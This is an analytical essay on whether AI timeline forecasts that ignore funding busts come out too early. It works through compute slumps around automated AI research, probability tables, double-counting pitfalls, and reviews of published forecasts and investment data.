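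A slump would be less harmful than it might seem, even in the pessimistic version, where experiments need more compute because the largest models keep getting bigger. If research compute and training runs stopped growing at the same time, a developer could run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and its algorithms would improve at their usual pace. The slump would remove only the growth in training compute. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and training compute normally grows fivefold, *s* is about 0.44.

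The same version makes it unlikely that AI could advance rapidly on existing chips, since a vast number of AI researchers could run no more experiments than a small team. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on this mixed and says it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If AI gets better at learning from small experiments, *s* could rise well above 0.5.

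### Slumps shortly before and after automation

How much a slump matters may depend on whether it comes before or after AI can do most of the research. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, shows why. It follows AI from an automated coder to systems that surpass the best human experts in every scientific field. By the end, the same compute supports research ten times as fast as at the start. Compute normally doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. With these settings, AI covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three.

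By this formula, a one-year halt in compute growth delays the endpoint by about seven months if it begins when the automated coder arrives, but by about one month if it begins a year later. The later halt causes less delay because AI is by then speeding up its own research so much that additional compute hardly matters.

That result depends on AI making good use of existing chips. If AI instead produced ideas faster than it could test them on those chips, compute would become the main limit just as research labour became abundant. Then *s* would fall towards zero, and a one-year halt in compute growth would delay AI's arrival by nearly a year.

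A slump shortly before automation could therefore set AI back the most. With *s* still at 0.1, a two-year halt would delay automated research, and everything AI would discover afterwards, by 1.8 years. If *s* jumped to 0.9 once research was automated, a two-year halt starting just after that would cause a delay of less than three months. The earlier halt would also leave AI much further behind on any given date. If automated research made ten years of progress at the ordinary rate in one year, a one-year delay would temporarily leave AI behind by ten years of ordinary progress.

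Automation doesn't guarantee that progress can speed up without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from models that had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate, so progress still depended on growth in compute and staff. The gain per point seems to be rising, but a slump could hold it below 15% for as long as it kept experiments scarce.

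Faster research might not end the slump either. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at the wider range of work that customers pay for. A developer's research tools could then improve rapidly while its revenue remained too low to fund its next data centre.

AI may take over research soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Data centres already under construction would keep compute growing for a year or two after a funding cut, so a cut in 2027 would slow compute growth in 2028 or 2029. If OpenAI meets its target, most of that slowdown would come after research is automated,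 but if it misses by a year or two, the slowdown would come just before.

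## Whether leaving out funding cuts makes forecasts too early

A funding slump that would delay AI by a year should change a forecast only in proportion to the slump's chance of happening. If the chance is one in four, the average arrival date moves three months later. The date shouldn't move at all if the forecaster has already allowed for periods of low funding.

### When the omission matters

A forecast that leaves out funding busts will tend to be too early if it projects spending as an uninterrupted boom, if a bust could slow AI progress before the milestone arrives, and if nothing else it leaves out would make the date earlier.

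It is fairly easy to check whether a forecast's spending path allows for funding cuts. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for three years out of every four and doesn't grow in the fourth. Its average growth over the cycle is then 3.3-fold a year. A forecaster who assumes that average has already allowed for busts, even without mentioning them, but assuming fivefold growth every year leaves them out.

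Construction already under way keeps compute growing for a year or two after investors withdraw, so a funding cut delays an AI milestone only if it begins well before the milestone is due. If investors lost confidence in early 2027 and compute growth halved in 2029 and 2030, a milestone due in mid-2028 would still arrive on time, but one due in mid-2030 would arrive nearly a year late.

### A bust with a 30% chance

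Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach some milestone between 2029 and 2033, with a 20% chance for each year, as long as funding holds up. Suppose there is also a 30% chance of a funding bust, which would come too late to affect a 2029 arrival but would delay any later one by two years. The new forecast gives 70% weight to the original and 30% to the delayed version. For example, of the original 20% chance for 2030, 14 percentage points stay in 2030 and 6 move to 2032.

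| Chance of arrival | No bust | Bust equally likely however fast AI progresses | Bust only where AI was due in 2032 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 2031 | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 2032 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2033 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2034 | 0 | 6% | 15% |
| 2035 | 0 | 6% | 15% |
| By the end of 2031 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Median | 2031 | 2032 | 2031 |
| Delay to the mean | None | 0.48 years | 0.6 years |

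When the bust is equally likely in every case, the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 60% to 48%. The median moves a full year, from 2031 to 2032, but only because the example uses whole years and 48% is just under half. The mean moves by about half a year.

### Counting slow progress twice

Weak returns can be a symptom of slow progress. If new models disappoint, customers buy less and investors withdraw, so busts happen mostly in cases where AI was going to be late anyway. The last column of the table shows an extreme version, where the same 30% chance of a bust falls only on cases where AI was due in 2032 or 2033. Busts delay those cases further, which makes the mean arrival date 0.6 years later. But the chance of arrival by 2031 stays at 60%, and a forecaster would be wrong to lower it to 48%, because in this version nobody cuts funding when AI is progressing quickly.

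A forecaster can also count the delay twice. Suppose they put a 40% probability on 2032 and 2033 partly because they expected investors to lose patience. Those dates already account for a funding cut, so adding two years for a bust would count it again. To avoid this, the forecaster needs to estimate dates as if money never ran short, then add the delay to those.

### Busts that happen while AI is doing well

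Price competition or higher interest rates can reduce budgets even if AI is progressing quickly. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give a formula that shows how strongly interest rates could matter. Leaving aside the chance of future breakthroughs, the amount of equipment an AI company should own is proportional to

productivity × (1 ÷ (required return + depreciation))^(1 ÷ (1 − *α*))

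where *α* is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Take *α* as one-third and let a fifth of the equipment wear out each year. If investors raise the return they require from 10% to 15%, the company should own 21% less equipment, although its AI is as productive as before.

This kind of bust can delay AI that would otherwise have arrived in 2030 or 2031, so the table's middle column describes it better. A realistic forecast probably needs to include both busts caused by slow progress and busts with unrelated causes. If each accounts for half of the 30%, the chance of arrival by 2031 is 54% and the median stays at 2031.

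### Booms that forecasters left out

Spending can also exceed the forecast. Suppose the example has a 30% chance of a boom as well as a 30% chance of a bust, and a boom makes AI arrive a year earlier if it was due in 2031 or later. The chance of arrival by 2031 is then 54% instead of 48%, and the average delay falls from 0.48 years to 0.3 years.

Forecasts of investment have recently been too low. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter estimated that Alphabet would spend $255 billion on capital projects in 2027 and Meta $195 billion. By November, Alphabet had told investors to expect more than $300 billion, and S&P expected more than $225 billion from Meta. Both June estimates were at least 13% below the newer figures.

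Spending more than a forecast assumes brings arrival dates forward, but it can also make a bust more likely, because each additional data centre raises the revenue that companies need later.

### What the AI Futures authors adjust for

The *AI Futures Model* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's own dates alongside the model's, so readers can see what the two correct by hand. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The update mentions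 money only as a sign of how useful coding agents had become, noting that Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

In its next update, AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier again. Lifland still put his date later than the model's because of data shortages and possible mistakes, and Kokotajlo stayed close to the model. A third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered the chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, partly to allow for unknown problems and partly because AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Halstead mentioned investment as a reason for earlier dates, because he had become more optimistic about capital expenditure since December, when the model's inputs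 were set. None of the three gave a funding cut as a reason for later dates.

AI Futures Project told a reader that the model already assumes slower growth in compute and staff in later years, and it counts investment among the limits that could slow that growth. A forecaster who pushed these dates back to account for a full bust might therefore count some of the slowdown twice.

It is also unclear whether the forecast dates are meant to account for busts. The forecast now covers what will happen if AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible". Its example of what this excludes is a government slowing AI down, and it doesn't mention investors losing patience and cutting funding. If the condition excludes funding cuts too, the dates aren't wrong for leaving them out, but anyone who wants to know when AI will actually arrive has to account for them.

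The latest update also introduced a method based on revenue. The leading developer's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The authors estimate that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they would expect of a company with an automated coder. If a price war halved revenue without changing what AI could do, this method would delay the forecast for the automated coder by four or five months, because revenue would take that long to double again. The method adds this delay by treating lower revenue as a sign of weaker AI, without reducing any developer's compute.

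### The record of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts

Cotra and Davidson both left out funding cuts, yet their dates now look too late rather than too early. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a forum post that put newer data into Davidson's model, reports that the model originally assumed effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's data implied about 12-fold. A 10,000-fold increase takes ten years at the slower rate and less than four at the faster one.

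The post also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which put them closer to full automation than Davidson had assumed. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The new estimate alone moved it to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028.

Spending explains little of this error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of compute, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency tripled each year. (The blog puts the growth they expected in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the forum post, and actual growth at 10.7-fold.)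 Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where easy gains were already running out, and had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model.

The record is therefore poor evidence that forecasters are too gloomy about investment. But it shows that a mistake about something else can change a forecast much more than leaving out a funding bust. Davidson's date moved by about ten years, compared with half a year for the bust in the example.

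*Takeoff Speeds Update* also includes a slowdown for financial reasons. It projected that keeping compute on trend after about 2030 would cost a frontier company close to $1 trillion, which investors would be unlikely to provide unless AI seemed very close to AGI. The central scenario therefore slows compute growth from 2025 onward, and slows algorithmic progress at half that rate. Adding a bust to that scenario would risk double counting the slowdown. The aggressive scenario keeps the old growth rates and assumes more capable AI at the start. It predicted full automation in 2026, and that year is nearly over.

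Even the central scenario may have understated how much money developers need. In a comment under the post, the author accepted that a training run is only a small part of the compute bill. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. At that ratio, a company that wants to spend $10 billion on a training run needs a yearly compute budget of about $175 billion. It could therefore run short of money much earlier than it would if it only had to pay for the training run.

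### Would a crash delay AI by much?

Forum writers disagree about whether forecasts that leave out funding cuts are too early. Much of the disagreement is about whether growth would recover, because a lasting slowdown can delay AI far more than a temporary slump of the same depth.

The reader whom Todd later partly reassured argued that a bust could cause a long delay. In the reader's view, compute and algorithms have improved exponentially because investment and the number of researchers have grown exponentially, so a bust would slow progress in both. The reader thought a shortage of money would have harmed the iPhone much less, because Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way of investing it.

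*Finance and AI Timelines*, written in 2025, argues that in a bear market investors would demand profits, so companies would move staff from automating AI research to building products such as ad-supported search or customer service agents. Revenue from these products might eventually pay for the data centres needed to reach AGI, but more slowly than investors would have.

The post predicted that developers would make this change within 12 to 18 months, but Dylan Patel estimates that research still took half of the leading developers' compute in August 2026. Automating programming has also turned out to be one of the best ways to make money from AI, so paying customers want some of the same abilities that speed up research. The argument would be stronger if a bust also reduced coding revenue.

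Commenters on the post thought AI development would continue without outside investors. They said Google had just caught up with the leaders and could pay for its own research, and that the American and Chinese governments might step in to avoid losing a race. One commenter argued that AI was only a few steps from superintelligence regardless of the economy. The same commenter also pointed out that a slowdown could give supporters of a pause time to negotiate one, which might make the delay outlast the bust.

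The argument for a very long delay depends on budgets having grown unusually fast. *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes the view that AGI "could take quite a long time" once progress drops to a slower pace. If companies can't keep multiplying their spending, progress has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and the possible arrival dates for AGI spread out over many years. This is a good argument that a lasting slowdown would cause a long delay, but a crash followed by a recovery would not have the same effect.

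*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* treats signs of a bubble as evidence against near-term AGI. It cites the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the age of scaling is over, and a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely to lead to AGI. On this view, a crash would mostly be a symptom of scaling falling short. Someone who agreed would already expect AGI to take a long time, so they should add little further delay for the crash itself. The evidence is also weaker now, because AI time horizons were doubling every four months by June 2026.

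*Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, a blog post from autumn 2025, disagrees and expects a crash to slow AI only slightly in most cases. Share prices can fall sharply even when little has changed. AI shares dropped sharply in early 2025 after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, although the blogger thought the news should, if anything, have raised them.

High share prices may also reflect a small chance of enormous success. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion and is otherwise worth $1 trillion. Investors should value it at $1.9 trillion. Nine times out of ten, that success doesn't come and the price falls by 47%, even though the company has done as well as most people expected. The blogger says a fall would reflect a real slowdown if it were caused by lower expectations of what AI will be able to do.

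A commenter objected that developers depend on raising huge sums for data centres and staff, and another suggested that governments could pay. The objection is more serious now because far more of the construction depends on debt. But the main developers have much more revenue than they did then, and Anthropic has its large reserve.

### How likely is a bust?

Most estimates concern share prices rather than training budgets. *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* gives roughly a 25% chance that the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, will fall by 20% and stay down for six months within the next few years. According to the post, the wider market has had about five such falls in 50 years. That is about 10% a year, or 27% over three years, so the estimate includes little or no extra risk from AI.

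The blogger also ran a poll, in which people who worked in AI were about as likely as everyone else to say there was a bubble (42.5% versus 41.7%). But respondents could have meant very different things by a bubble, and we can't use an informal poll to estimate the probability of a funding cut.

In October 2026, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt cost about $12 a year. If lenders would recover 40% after a default, that price implies a 20% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, since sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. CoreWeave is one of the industry's more heavily indebted companies.

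A fall in share prices doesn't always lead to a large cut in investment. Technology shares fell steeply in 2022, but by Wachter and Wachter's count, the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle fell only from $155 billion to $150 billion in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024. AI was a much smaller part of these companies' spending then, so 2022 is only a rough guide to the effect of disappointing AI returns.

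Suppose the chance of a market fall is 25%, and half of such falls lead to a bust like the one in the example. The chance of a bust is then 12.5% instead of 30%. The chance of arrival by 2031 falls from 60% to 55%, and the mean arrival date becomes only about ten weeks later.

### What current investment implies about expected returns

Wachter and Wachter infer from companies' AI spending what those companies must expect to gain. They assume the last dollar of investment just breaks even. In their model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to AI's productivity, so the growth of investment shows how much more productive companies expect AI to become. The spending they project through 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. They warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

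Large gains could therefore still disappoint. If productivity only doubled, the companies should own 26% less equipment than they would have built. A fifth of it wears out each year, so they could stop buying for about 16 months before they needed more. Some economists expect much less than a doubling. Wachter and Wachter contrast their result with a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economy-wide productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

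Industry forecasts for 2030 suggest that companies hope for further leaps. Wachter and Wachter represent this with a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in each of two years, which leaves a one-in-four chance that neither jump happens. In that case, AI would add a total of 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030 and make up 8% of the economy. In the most favourable case, it would add 58 points and make up 39%.

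That one-in-four chance isn't an estimate of how likely a bust is. The paper uses 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not because data pointed to it. In its model, productivity can jump or stay the same but never fall, and companies can always raise money, so there are no credit squeezes. The model does suggest how much success investors are already counting on.

### The smallest model that could settle the question

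A forecaster could measure the bias by adding random revenue, a financing limit and fallible beliefs to an existing model. Each year, the model would calculate

revenue = expected revenue × surprise

Part of the surprise would depend on how fast AI was improving and part on prices, interest rates and customers. Spending on compute would be whichever is smaller, the developer's plan or the money it can find from operating cash, reserves, lenders and shareholders. Lenders and shareholders would provide more when they expected higher revenue, and would revise their expectations each year:

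new expected growth = old expected growth + *w* × (actual growth − old expected growth)

Here *w*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how strongly they react to news. If they expected 200% growth, saw 100%, and had a *w* of 0.5, they would now expect 150%. Unlike the planner in *GATE*, they could lose confidence as well as gain it.

The forecaster would then run the model thousands of times with the financing limit and thousands of times without it, using the same surprises in both sets. The difference in arrival dates would be the effect of the limit. Slow technical progress would appear in both sets, so the comparison wouldn't count it twice.

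AI Futures Project already simulates the leading developer's training run, partly to estimate what would happen if policies reduced the compute available for AI. A modeller could use the same simulation for a reduction caused by investors. It would be harder to choose *w*, or to estimate how much a given change in expectations would affect funding, because there have been so few disappointments in the current boom. OpenAI's smaller funding round in autumn 2026 is one of the few cases, and investors had other reasons to hesitate.

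Good and bad surprises could be equally common and still slow AI on average, because chip supply limits how fast compute can grow in good years. Suppose a forecast assumes that compute grows fivefold every year. If growth instead falls to twofold in half of all years, and chip factories can't support more than sixfold growth in the other half, compute grows about 3.5-fold a year on average and the forecast is too early. To bring the average back to fivefold, compute would have to grow 12.5-fold in every good year.
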